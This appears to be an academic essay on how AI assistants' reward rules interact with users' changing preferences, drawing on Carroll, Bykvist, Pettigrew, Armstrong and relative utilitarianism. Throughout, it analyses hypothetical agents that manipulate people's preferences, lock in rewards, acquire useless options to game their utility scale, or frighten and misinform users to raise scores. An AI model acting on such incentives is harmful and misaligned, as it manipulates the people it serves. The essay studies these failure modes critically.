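Initial reward protects whatever preferences the person has when somebody measures them. If Bob starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories, the agent leaves him alone. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the agent always shows him conspiracy theories, and if he goes back to being uninterested, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting the term "value lock-in", which other writers use for the worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society.

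The agent may have produced the starting state itself. Suppose an earlier version of Ana's assistant, trained on real-time reward, has already made her a gardener, and the developer then switches to initial reward. The new assistant measures her preferences, finds v, and moves her to the farm. If she begins to miss music, the assistant has a reason to talk her out of it, because she might leave the farm. Measuring her preferences again every year wouldn't necessarily help, since she might ask each time to stay as she is.

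Something similar happens in the *Overcooked* kitchen. Under real-time reward, the robot blocked the plates so that its partner would learn to love onions. Under initial reward, it has the opposite incentive. The player starts out caring only about the score and about delivering soup. She wanders to the far side of the kitchen, finds nothing to do there, and notices that she could drop an onion into a pot on her way back. This would help the score and take her almost no effort, but the robot stands in her way because it would also make her like onions more, and she would then spend time on them that her original self would rather she spent on deliveries.

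Natural-shifts reward avoids this problem if the player would have picked up the onion anyway, but a natural change isn't always a good one. Suppose Bob's other apps were going to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The agent would judge its later steps by the preferences he would have as a conspiracy theorist, and show him more conspiracy theories. Under constrained real-time reward, it couldn't steer him away from them even if he had asked it to. Neither rule allows for helping people become better than they would have been without the agent, which is the main purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

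### Derek the poet

An agent that ignores a person's future preferences can still have a reason to influence them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he doesn't expect it to make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

Initial reward uses the ambitious Derek's ratings for everything, so the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs. The Derek who lives this life rates it at −10 per step, but his ratings don't count. Natural-shifts reward gives the same result. If the assistant did nothing, Derek would stay ambitious and never write, so this rule also uses the ambitious Derek's ratings. The assistant leaves him alone only under constrained real-time reward.

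The objection doesn't depend on the figure of −10. On any scale, the poet would rather the assistant had done nothing.

Derek's preferences change as a side effect of giving him what he wants, but an assistant can also change someone's preferences in order to satisfy the original ones. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. If the assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he drinks two. His original self scores this outcome 0, the best score available, and scores the earlier situation −1. Once anxious, he scores the new outcome −5. An agent maximising initial reward would still make him anxious, because changing his preferences is the easiest way to satisfy his original ones.

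The table shows what an agent would do under each rule. Bob and Diana start in their original states. The last row covers the recommender that chooses between clickbait and ordinary news, where showing the news counts as inaction.

| Case | Initial reward | Natural-shifts reward | Constrained real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | city orchestra | city orchestra | city orchestra |
| Bob | leaves him alone | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
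| Diana | leaves her on the couch | leaves her on the couch | leaves her on the couch |
| Derek | pushes him into poetry | pushes him into poetry | leaves him alone |
| News reader | clickbait | clickbait | ordinary news |

The reader gets clickbait for the same reason Derek gets poetry. She likes it when she first sees it, and the preferences she has once she is disillusioned are not counted.

### Bykvist on lives that nobody leads

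Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, argues for the opposite approach, in which the person leading a life is the only one whose opinion of it counts. The argument starts with someone deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will prefer being single, and if she stays single, she will prefer being married. In the fuller version of the story, marriage gives her perfectionist ideas that her own marriage can't live up to. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, gives numbers that fit the case:

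| | Her rating of married life | Her rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist compares how she rates marriage if she is married (−2) with how she rates single life if she is single (6), and concludes that single life is better for her. The 8 she gives marriage if she is single doesn't count, because she never has that marriage. More generally, Bykvist holds that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to prudence, that is, to what you should do for your own sake.

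Bykvist also considers using the person's actual preferences to judge how good every possible life would be for her, which resembles initial reward. The objection is that another life would still be judged by her actual preferences, however much her character would have changed in it. The theory would then lose the main attraction of basing well-being on preferences, which is that it can adapt to what different people are like.

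In Ana's case, Bykvist's rule amounts to scoring by the resulting person, with the same tie between the orchestra and the farm. But Bykvist suggests setting the zero at things the person is indifferent to, meaning that she doesn't mind whether they happen. Liking something then means preferring it to something she is indifferent to. This settles the marriage case, since she would dislike one life and like the other. It doesn't settle Ana's case if both versions of her like their lives, because we'd still have to compare how much they like them. It may also be hard to find the zero for a whole life, because whether Ana minds not living on the farm depends on where she would live instead.

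Bykvist has two arguments against adding up every version's ratings, and both apply to the fixed-weight sum. In the first argument, a person would rate one life 0 and another 20, whichever of the two she led. The second life looks better, and it has the higher total, 40 to 0. If a third life is also open to her, and leading it would make her rate the first life 50 and the second 5, the totals become 50 and 45. The first life then ranks higher because of the ratings of a version of her who may never exist.

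This is a serious problem for an agent that can produce many versions of a person. If Ana's assistant learned how to turn her into a sailor or an accountant, the views on orchestras she would hold as either one would start to count, even if the assistant never used the ability. A defender of the fixed-weight sum would have to say which possible Anas count, and it would be a mistake to include every one the assistant could create.

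The other argument is less convincing. Suppose a person would rate two lives equally whichever one she led, both at −20 if she led the first and both at 20 if she led the second. Each life's ratings sum to 0, so the lives tie. Bykvist finds this absurd, since she would detest the first life and love the second. But the two sets of ratings differ only by a constant, 40, and adding a constant to every rating in a set doesn't change how the fixed-weight sum ranks the lives. This also prevents an agent from gaining by making people rate everything higher. If the 40 reflects a real difference between loathing and love, Bykvist is right that the sum misses something important. An agent that can't measure that difference reliably may still do better to ignore it.

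Like real-time reward, Bykvist's rule can override a preference that every version of the person shares. She might rate the first of two lives at 0 and the second at −2 if she led the first, but at 8 and 6 if she led the second. The rule then selects the second life, although she would prefer the first either way. A person might accept this reasoning about her own life, but it is more worrying when an assistant acts on it against her wishes. Bykvist assumes that all the preferences in the model are already rational, autonomous and authentic, which would exclude many manipulated ones. But this leaves open whether preferences that an assistant produced can be autonomous, which is a large part of what we want to know.

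In Bykvist's model, each version of a person also holds her attitudes for her whole life, so whichever life she leads, the version who would have led the other never exists. If Ana stays a musician, the gardener never exists, and Bykvist's argument is a good reason to ignore what the gardener would have thought of the orchestra. But the argument doesn't justify ignoring the musician's dread of the farm, because the musician exists whatever the assistant does.

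Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, makes a related point against a later paper in which Bykvist applies the same rule to periods within one life. Someone who loves grapes may know that she'll dislike them when she is old. If she still rates having grapes in old age highly, she is probably imagining eating them with her present tastes and doesn't really care what her older self eats, so we can ignore that rating. But if she does care what happens later, Moreno sees no reason to discount her attitude just because it concerns a time when she will feel differently. Ana's dread of a life without music is presumably this kind of attitude.

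### The "as judged by themselves" test

The same dispute arises in practice in the debate about nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the test of the person's own later judgement, which they call the "as judged by themselves" test. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) spells out the conditions. We imagine the person after the nudge, with plenty of time to think, all the relevant evidence and no irrational habits of thought, and ask whether she is glad that she was nudged. Being glad of her choice is not enough, since some people would rather make their own mistakes.

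The test works well for cafeteria menus that list the salads first, because the diner wanted to be healthy all along. Paul and Sunstein raised the problem that a nudge can also turn someone into a person who approves of it. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. The new parent comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) has a more sinister version, in which the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. This intervention also passes, even after the parent has learned about the methods.

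An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. That blocks the adoption nudge, but Pettigrew thinks it wrongly allows another. The numbers below are for two people who might adopt. The first is the one just described, and the second ends up unhappy. If either doesn't adopt, the "before" ratings stay the same.

| Person and time | Rating of child-free life | Rating of life as a parent |
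|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers being a parent at both times, so the nudge passes the repaired test. But adopting takes this person from a life rated 120 to a life rated 12.

Pettigrew still asks at both times, but uses the weighted average of the present and future selves' preferences in place of the person's preferences at that moment. Suppose the present self gets a weight of 3/4. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, adopting scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, which is more than 12, so the nudge passes.

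So a government may sometimes nudge people into parenthood when they would currently rather not have children. With these numbers, it may do so unless the present self gets at least about 97% of the weight, because the preferences of the parent whom the nudge creates also count, and that parent's rating of 128 is large. As with Aneri's choice of job, the result also depends on where the zero is set. Adding 116 to both of the unhappy parent's later ratings would make that nudge permissible too.

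As a safeguard, Pettigrew requires that the weights be the person's own. If she hasn't settled on any, the government needs strong evidence about which ones she would choose. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' goals, which Pettigrew compares to party propaganda in schools. The objection applies to any powerful actor that shapes people's goals, so it would presumably cover an assistant that someone relies on every day. But the safeguard requires knowledge that is hard to get, as Pettigrew admits, and an assistant that gains from a high score would have a reason to assume weights that raise it.

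### How much authority the present person has

The best case for letting present Ana decide is that the assistant works for her and she is the only version of Ana who can consent before it acts. The gardener can approve afterwards, but by then the assistant has shaped the person giving the approval. Many of our ideals also don't depend on our continuing to hold them. Bykvist, who rejects giving the actual self this authority, points out that you can want to be honest in the future even if by then you no longer care about honesty. Someone who replaced that ideal with an easier one would not have helped you live up to it.

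The case against judging by Ana's present preferences is that they will soon be her past preferences. Pettigrew discusses a theory of rational choice on which people should pick the plan they now like best and then stick to it. On this theory, anyone who planned a whole life could never afterwards act on a new preference. Pettigrew sees no clear reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. Binding a later self also removes options she would have chosen, which on many accounts reduces her autonomy.

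It is also unclear when a person must endorse her preferences for them to count as her own. If endorsing them while she has them is enough, an addict's preferences may count. But many devoted parents' preferences don't count if she must endorse them before she has them. Ana's love of music also had a cause, perhaps a pushy father or earlier software, so coming first doesn't make it more authentic than a love of gardening.

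These arguments are partly about different decisions. Ana has a strong claim to decide whether the assistant may change her, and a weaker claim to decide how it should treat her once she has changed for other reasons. Judging by initial reward lets her decide both. Her dread of the farm is a good reason for the assistant not to make her a gardener, but a poor reason to keep booking her into rehearsals if she takes up gardening after a divorce.

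Requiring consent to the change would protect Ana, but it might not protect Derek. He already knows that poetry may not make him happy, and he could well agree to let the assistant push him. If he understands how much he will hate it and still agrees, refusing to help means siding with a future poet who will exist only if the assistant helps.

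## Giving every utility function the same range

An assistant that gives weight to both the gardener and present Ana has to decide how many units of u one unit of v is worth. If it adds the raw numbers without doing so, the function with the largest numbers tends to dominate the total. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, gives the example of someone choosing how many people to create. She gives a tiny credence to a theory on which value is average utility multiplied by two to the power of the population. If one of her options is to create ten thousand people, that theory outweighs all the others she gives credence to. To prevent this, Armstrong worked with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill on rules that set each function's scale using only that function.

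For each utility function, take the expected utility of every policy the agent could follow. Call the highest of these max, the lowest min and the average mean, where the average gives every policy the same weight unless there is a reason to do otherwise. Three simple rules follow:

- Zero-one, also called min-max, divides the function by max − min. It treats moving from the worst policy to the best as equally important for both versions.
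- Mean-max divides it by max − mean. It treats moving from a random policy to the best one as equally important.
- Min-mean divides it by mean − min. It treats moving from the worst policy to a random one as equally important.

Zero-one is named for a further step, which shifts each function so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. This shift doesn't change how policies rank under a fixed-weight sum.

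Ana's assistant has four policies, each of which leads to one of the four outcomes for certain. Both u and v run from 0 to 10, but the mean of u is 6.25 and the mean of v is 3.75. The equal-weight sums are:

| Rule | Divides u by | Divides v by | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | C: country town |
| Mean-max | 3.75 | 6.25 | 2.67 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.60 | A: city orchestra |
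| Min-mean | 6.25 | 3.75 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 2.29 | 2.67 | D: remote farm |

Zero-one makes one unit of v worth 1 unit of u, within the narrow range where the country town wins. Mean-max makes it worth 0.6 units of u, and min-mean makes it worth 1.67.

Mean-max favours the musician because she likes most of the list. A random choice would give her 6.25 out of 10 on average, so she has only 3.75 to gain from an assistant that does exactly what she wants. The gardener has 6.25 to gain. Mean-max counts these two gains as equal, which makes each of the musician's units worth more than each of the gardener's.

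Armstrong finds mean-max the most appealing, because the job of an agent with a single utility function is to move the outcome from random to best. An assistant that knew nothing about what Ana wanted might as well pick a policy at random, so max − mean is also what it would gain on average by learning what she wanted. The minimum has no such meaning, and Armstrong doesn't see why the worst possible outcome should matter. Armstrong also worries that depending on it leaves a rule open to extortion.

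### Changes that shouldn't matter

Another way to compare the rules is to make a change that ought to be irrelevant and check whether it affects the scales. One such change is adding a duplicate option, which has the same expected utility as an existing option according to every function. A duplicate can't raise the maximum or lower the minimum, so it doesn't affect the zero-one scales. But it usually changes the mean, and therefore the scales set by the other two rules.

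The chamber group (B) is nearly a duplicate of the city orchestra (A). If we remove it, the mean-max totals become 2.14 for A, 2.29 for C and 2.00 for D, so the assistant moves Ana to the country town (C) because it has lost an option it wasn't going to choose. Mean-max also selects the country town if we keep all four outcomes and add a second farm identical to the first, and it selects the farm if we add a third. Min-mean shifts in the opposite direction, selecting the farm when there is one, the country town when there are two, and the orchestra when there are three.

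A developer could avoid this by giving the three farms the combined weight of one. But then somebody has to decide which options are really the same and how much weight each group should get.

Another change is to let the agent react to something nobody cares about. Armstrong's examples include the exact colour of a distant star and the ink used in a proposal. If the assistant sees whether the star is slightly red or slightly blue before it acts, it has sixteen policies instead of four, including "orchestra if red, farm if blue". When both colours are equally likely, each policy's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its two possible outcomes. For the musician, the best policy still scores 10, the worst still scores 0, and the average over all sixteen is still 6.25, so none of the three rules changes its scale. Armstrong considers this test important because, if a rule fails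 it, we can't safely leave irrelevant facts out of the calculation. Rules based on the spread of a function's values around their mean, such as variance, fail it.

The third change is to reverse a function. Suppose the changed Ana wanted exactly the opposite of what the musician wants, so her function was −u. With equal weights, we would expect the two functions to cancel out and leave the assistant indifferent, and under zero-one they do. But mean-max divides the musician's function by 3.75 and the reversed one by 6.25, so the assistant always does what the musician wants. Under min-mean, it always does what the changed Ana wants.

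| Change | Zero-one | Mean-max | Min-mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a duplicate option | no effect | can change the scale | can change the scale |
| Merging indistinguishable choices | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Reversing a utility function | no effect | can change the scale | can change the scale |

Of the rules Armstrong examined, only zero-one passes all three tests, although Armstrong also calls it the dumbest. All of the rules are vulnerable to lying, since a utility function can sometimes do better if a different function is submitted in its place.

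In 2019, Armstrong still liked mean-max but admitted, in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, that the random policy it uses isn't well defined. One possible replacement is a "random dictator", which picks one of the utility functions at random and follows the policy that function ranks highest. For Ana, this means a coin flip between the orchestra and the farm, which is worth 5 to the musician and 5 to the gardener. Each would therefore gain another 5 from her favourite outcome. One unit of v is then worth one unit of u, and the country town comes out best whether or not the list includes the chamber group or extra farms.

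The random dictator also has a weakness, because each function's scale depends on what the others want. A reader pointed out in a comment on the 2019 post that if each version could choose which policy to submit to the draw, she might submit one that was slightly worse for herself and much worse for the other. The other version would then have more to gain from her own favourite policy, so each of her units would count for less.

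### Moving the ends of the scale

Zero-one ignores duplicates, but it is very sensitive to options at the extremes. Suppose the assistant gains a fifth option, E, getting Ana a factory job so loud that it ruins her hearing. The gardener finds this no worse than a musical career and gives it 0. The musician finds it so bad that she would accept the farm in place of a coin flip between the orchestra and the factory, so E gets −10. Her range is now 20, while the gardener's is still 10. The totals become 1.0 for the orchestra, 0.95 for the chamber group, 1.3 for the country town, 1.5 for the farm and 0 for the factory.

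So the assistant sends Ana to the farm because it could have sent her to the factory, which is far worse, even though it never uses that option and neither version of her wants it to. Adding E to the list also affects mean-max, though less strongly, changing its choice from the orchestra to the country town.

If the developer recalculates the scale whenever the assistant's abilities change, the assistant also has a reason to acquire options like E. Doing so raises the best available total from 1.1 to 1.5, although no outcome becomes better for either version. Removing the farm also changes the scale, shrinking the musician's range to 4 and the gardener's to 5, so that the orchestra ties with the country town. Someone who wanted Ana to stay in the city could help bring that about by making the farm unavailable.

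*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) mentions that the economist Kenneth Arrow noticed in 1951 how options nobody should choose can affect the zero-one scale. The paper uses a measure that sets the ends of the scale using only the Pareto frontier, the options that can't be improved for one person without making things worse for another. The factory is not on the frontier, because the orchestra is better for the musician and no worse for the gardener. Leaving the factory out restores the original scale, and the country town wins again.

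This repair blocks only the crudest versions of the problem. Suppose the assistant finds a farm with slightly better soil next to a deafening quarry. The gardener gives it 10.1, slightly more than the original farm, so the new farm is on the frontier. But the musician gives it −10, which doubles her range as before, so the original farm wins.

A developer could instead fix the list of options permanently. That removes the incentive to acquire terrible options, but the developer still has to write the list, and a real assistant has far too many policies to enumerate. One comment on Armstrong's first post warns that methods that require enumeration are often impractical or open to manipulation by whoever does the enumerating. Another objects that min-max lets very remote possibilities determine behaviour, and suggests giving a dollar the same value according to every theory. Armstrong replies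 that the ends of the scale are the best and worst expected results of any policy the agent could follow, rather than the best and worst things that could conceivably happen. This does narrow the scale, but by less as the agent becomes more powerful.

### Zero-one and the resulting person

The zero-one rule can also be used with scoring by the resulting person, because it sets both the unit and the zero. Adding a constant to v no longer affects the result, because the rule moves the gardener's worst outcome back to 0. The scores are 1.0 for the orchestra, 0.9 for the chamber group, 0.5 for the country town and 1.0 for the farm, so the orchestra and the farm tie, as they did with the original numbers.

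Such ties are common if the scale covers only what the assistant can do, because any version who gets her favourite available outcome scores 1, whatever that outcome is like. If the city orchestra has no vacancy, the chamber group becomes the musician's best available outcome, so its score rises to 1 and ties with the farm's again.

If the scale also covers outcomes the assistant can't bring about, the two versions no longer tie, and the assistant favours the one it can bring closest to her own maximum. If the orchestra is full but a place in it still counts on the scale, the musician can reach only 0.9, so the assistant turns her into a gardener. If the musician also dreams of a solo career that she values at 20, even a place in the orchestra scores only 0.5. An agent that uses this rule therefore has a reason to replace people who have high hopes with people whose highest hopes it can fulfil.

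The rule also discards the information that settled Bykvist's marriage case, which is that the woman would dislike being married and like being single. If the scale includes only those two lives, zero-one gives each of them 0, because whichever life she is living, she prefers the other.

### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the equal-weight sum of zero-one utilities relative utilitarianism. Since the 1990s, they have tried to derive it from more basic principles, which would give a reason for choosing the zero-one scale over others.

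Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the collective ranking of some options to depend only on how individuals rank those options. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) quote a passage explaining why anyone who wants to compare strengths of preference must give up this condition. To find out whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x, we have to look at how they compare x and y with other things. Dhillon and Mertens therefore weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the collective ranking depend on the intensity of people's preferences. They prove that relative utilitarianism is the only method that satisfies the weakened conditions.

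Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who ranks gambles on behalf of a group and never goes against a preference that everyone shares. By Harsanyi's theorem, the planner must be maximising a weighted sum of utilities. We can put each person's utilities on a zero-one scale and ask what the weights are. Three axioms then determine them:

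1. Separability: how the planner trades off two people's interests depends only on those two people's preferences. Each person's weight can then depend only on her own preferences.
2. Invariance: an option is redundant if some gamble over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. The weights must stay the same when people's opinions of redundant options change. If there are enough possible preferences and options, this forces each person's weight to be the same whatever she prefers.
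3. Anonymity: swapping two people's preferences doesn't change the collective ranking. This makes all the weights equal.

Börgers and Choo also found errors in the published version of an earlier proof, which first appeared in Dhillon's (1995) working paper, *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*. They don't know whether that proof can be repaired. Their own proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't apply to Ana's two versions. Brandl's (2020) *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* extends the approach to people who disagree about the facts, by averaging their beliefs and adding their zero-one utilities. That could be useful if the gardener and the musician also disagreed about, say, how lonely a farm is.

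Dhillon concludes that if any single axiom turns incomparable preferences into comparable utilities, it must be anonymity. Anonymity is easy to accept for citizens, who all exist and have equal standing, but harder to accept for Ana, because it makes a woman who exists interchangeable with one the assistant might create. It also makes the zero-one result depend on how many versions of a person we count, although duplicate options don't affect it. If Ana could become a gardener in two slightly different ways and we counted both gardeners, v would in effect get twice the weight and the farm would win.

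Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, explain the basis for the comparison more explicitly. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the difference between her zero-one utilities for the two. Their impartiality axiom says that if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength over a pair of options, and everyone else is indifferent, the options are equally good overall. Together with Harsanyi's axioms and a condition that people's preferences are sufficiently different, this axiom implies relative utilitarianism.

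The derivation is valid, but the choice of scale is one of its assumptions. Karni and Weymark call this choice a normative judgement that treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they don't. If there are objective facts about how well each person's life is going, the zero-one sum may not add them up correctly. Karni and Weymark reply that a sum that did might be unattractive, because it would be sensitive to differences in what people can enjoy.

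That reply is somewhat convincing when a government divides resources among citizens, since few people think someone should get less healthcare for having a placid temperament. It is less convincing for an assistant that can choose the temperament. Suppose the assistant could turn Ana into someone with only faint preferences, who would slightly rather live on a farm. On Pettigrew's view that the strength of a desire is a real quantity, this woman cares much less about the farm than the musician cares about the orchestra. Zero-one would still stretch her mild preference over the full range. A comment on Armstrong's post makes a similar complaint about moral theories, that min-max gives overwhelming weight to those that happen to attach no importance to bad outcomes.

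### Which options set the range

The axioms also leave open which options should set the ends of the scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives two versions of relative utilitarianism. One sets the ends using only the options on the current menu, and the other uses every possible option, available or not.

Where the utility scale comes from depends on which of two requirements we weaken. One is independence of irrelevant alternatives. The other is menu independence, which Arrow assumed without stating it, and which forbids the ranking of two options to change when another option leaves the menu. The scale has to come from the menu if we weaken only menu independence, and from all possible options if we weaken only independence of irrelevant alternatives.

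In both cases, the weakened requirement still applies to options that Peitler and Schlag call comparable. An option is comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over the remaining options, and the gamble can be different for each person. The chamber group is comparable because the musician finds it as good as a gamble between the orchestra and the farm, and the gardener finds it as good as the orchestra, so removing it can't affect the choice. The loud factory isn't comparable, because the musician thinks it is worse than everything else. Their proofs require at least eight possible options when there are two people, and with fewer than five, other methods also satisfy the axioms. Ana's table has four, but it would be easy to add more.

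They use an example from Pearce to show the problem with setting the scale from the menu alone. Under option x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth child dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the menu sets the scale, one extra toy counts as much as a child's life, and x wins by four to one. If the scale also includes possibilities in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy counts for very little and y wins.

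The same thing would happen with Ana if the assistant could choose only between the chamber group and the farm, and the menu set the scale. Each option would be best for one version of her and worst for the other, so both would total 1, however much the musician dreaded the farm. Whenever two versions rank two options in opposite order, adding their zero-one utilities with equal weights gives a tie. The assistant therefore needs information about other options before it can compare the strength of their preferences.

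Peitler and Schlag apply the menu version to the successive selves of one person who is spreading a fixed sum over her life. They assume that each self cares about present and future spending but not past spending. With two periods and no discounting, the first self values total spending, c₁ + c₂, while the second values only c₂. If the person has 1 unit to spend, both functions already range from 0 to 1, and their sum is c₁ + 2c₂. Money spent in the second period counts double because the first self enjoys looking forward to it and the second enjoys having it. With more periods, the weight keeps rising from one period to the next, so under this rule she should spend more as she gets older. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people don't care about their past spending, and Peitler and Schlag leave it to others to determine whether that is plausible.

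### Imagination and the ends of the scale

If the scale has to cover more than the menu, it could cover everything a person can imagine. Pettigrew considers this version and rejects it. Matching two utility functions at two points is enough to put them on one scale. Someone might think it true by definition that one person's worst outcome is exactly as bad for her as another person's is for him, and that their best outcomes are equally good for them.

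Pettigrew objects with two characters. Michael keeps thinking of worse things that could happen to the people he loves. Each one becomes the new bottom of his scale and raises his utility for everything above it, even a lemon ice cream. Kimmy keeps thinking of more wonderful possibilities, and each one becomes the new top of her scale and lowers her utility for everything else. But people can't make their lives better by imagining horrors, or worse by imagining delights.

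Some evidence suggests that people rate their lives this way. After a major calamity, some people report lower well-being at first, but soon return to roughly the level they reported before. One possible explanation is that they have now seen how bad things can get and have stretched their scale to include it. Pettigrew answers that this concerns the numbers people report, not how much they value things. He finds it much less plausible that imagining a new worst outcome changes how much someone values everything else.

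An assistant could exploit Michael's habit. Suppose Ana stays in the chamber group, which scores 0.9 on her zero-one scale. If the assistant describes a catastrophe so vivid that she ranks it at −90 on the scale of u, the chamber group's score rises to 0.99, though her job and her preferences among the four original outcomes haven't changed. The assistant could similarly protect her score by keeping her from hearing about solo careers.

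The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that the zero-one rule is nevertheless the only way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied. Weintraub summarises his argument in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a reply to Hausman's paper of the same name. On this summary, Hausman also holds that the rule is unfair, and that a theory of well-being is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people. He concludes that well-being can't consist in having one's preferences satisfied.

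The argument for the first step rests on what utility measures, not on fairness. If utility is only an outcome's position in someone's ranking, then comparing how well two people's preferences are satisfied means comparing their positions in their own rankings. Someone at the bottom has none of her preferences satisfied, and nobody can have fewer satisfied than that. Anyone who insists that one person's bottom is lower than another's must be thinking of something else, such as how miserable each of them feels. The same reasoning applies at the top. For positions in between, a ranking alone gives no distances, and counting the options above and below doesn't help, because there is no single correct way to count options. Preferences over gambles do give distances, but only as a proportion of the whole scale, so comparison is impossible unless the scale has a top and a bottom.

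Hausman's scale covers everything the person has conceived of, not just the options in a particular decision. That makes the view vulnerable to cases like Michael and Kimmy, and Hausman accepts that the rule rates people who are good at imagining bliss as worse off. But he sees this as a reason to reject the idea that well-being is preference satisfaction, not as a mistake in how the rule compares preferences.

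Weintraub thinks Hausman's arguments for the first step fail, and that the third step, if correct, would also undermine other plausible theories of what is good for people. Pettigrew would presumably reject the first step too, because if desires have real strengths, two people can both get exactly what they want most even though one wanted it far more.

The disagreement affects how Ana's assistant should be designed. If Hausman is right, an assistant whose only aim is to satisfy preferences can't do better than zero-one, and its incentives to lower her hopes or cause her nightmares are a reason to give it a different aim. If Pettigrew is right, the aim may be fine, but the assistant needs evidence of how strongly each version of Ana wants things, which the top and bottom of her scale don't provide.

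## Giving every utility function the same variance

The zero-one scale depends only on the best and worst options, even if Ana will never face either of them. Variance normalisation uses all the options. It sets each function's unit so that every function's values are equally spread out around that function's own average.

We first give each option x a weight μ(x), with the weights adding up to 1. Mathematicians call such a set of weights a measure. The mean and variance of a utility function w are then:

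m = Σ μ(x) w(x)

σ² = Σ μ(x) (w(x) − m)²

The rule divides each utility function w by its standard deviation, σ. If w assigns every option the same utility, σ is zero. In that case we don't rescale w, and it has no effect on the choice.

With equal weights on Ana's four outcomes, σ is 3.90 for u and 4.15 for v, so one unit of v counts as much as 0.94 units of u. Dividing each function by its σ and adding the results gives 2.57 for the orchestra (A), 2.31 for the chamber group (B), 2.75 for the country town (C) and 2.41 for the farm (D). The country town has the highest total.

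Reversing a utility function leaves its variance unchanged, so a version of Ana who wanted the exact opposite of what the musician wants would cancel the musician out, as under zero-one. Letting the assistant react to the colour of Armstrong's distant star halves both variances, so the exchange rate stays at 0.94.

### An equal say

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) is the main defence of the rule. It is mostly about moral uncertainty, and it starts from the principle that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what a person does. Suppose she is unsure whether to maximise people's average or total wellbeing. If we assume that the two theories agree about worlds containing one person, the total theory will determine almost every real decision about population, even if she thinks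 it unlikely, because the real world contains billions of people. If we instead assume that they agree about worlds containing 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory will determine almost everything.

One objection to giving theories equal say is that fairness is owed to people, not theories. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) accepts this as an objection to using equal say to discover how theories really compare. If a theory implies that little is at stake, we should represent it that way. But he thinks equal say is a reasonable way to reach a decision when there is no fact about how the theories compare. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that it could also keep a very unlikely theory with enormous stakes from determining every decision.

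They argue against range-based rules such as zero-one with the example of Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism. On this theory, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, the lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory were only 0.000001%.

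The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts almost every option near one end of its scale or the other. If half the options are at each end, its range is only 2 standard deviations. A theory with one superb option, one terrible option and 998 exactly halfway between has a range of about 45 standard deviations. Giving both theories the same variance therefore makes the absolutist theory's range much smaller than the other's, so ordinary lies no longer count as catastrophes.

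Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make "equal say" precise in two ways. The first is geometric. With n options, a utility function is a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate per option. Functions that give every option the same value lie on a straight line and have no influence, so we can measure a function's say by its distance from that line. The nearest point on the line gives every option the function's mean value. The Euclidean distance to that point is √n times the function's standard deviation, so giving all functions the same distance means giving them the same variance.

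Other definitions of distance lead to other rules. If we add up the differences along each coordinate, we have to equalise the average distance from the median option. If we use only the largest difference, we get zero-one again. The authors therefore don't rely on this argument alone.

### The theorem about influence

The second argument adapts the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one extra vote will decide an election. It asks what happens if we give a tiny extra weight p to a function w when we don't yet know what the other functions want. Let S be the weighted sum of all the functions before the change. Afterwards, the agent maximises (1 − p)S + pw. The proof then runs roughly as follows:

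1. When p is very small, the extra weight can change the decision only if two options are nearly tied for first place. The chance of a near-tie between three options is of order p², so we can ignore it.
2. Suppose that B is ahead of A in S, but w prefers A. The extra weight puts A ahead if B's lead is smaller than p/(1 − p) times w(A) − w(B).
3. If B's lead has a smooth probability distribution, the chance of such a small lead is about p × k × (w(A) − w(B)), where k is the probability density at a lead of zero.
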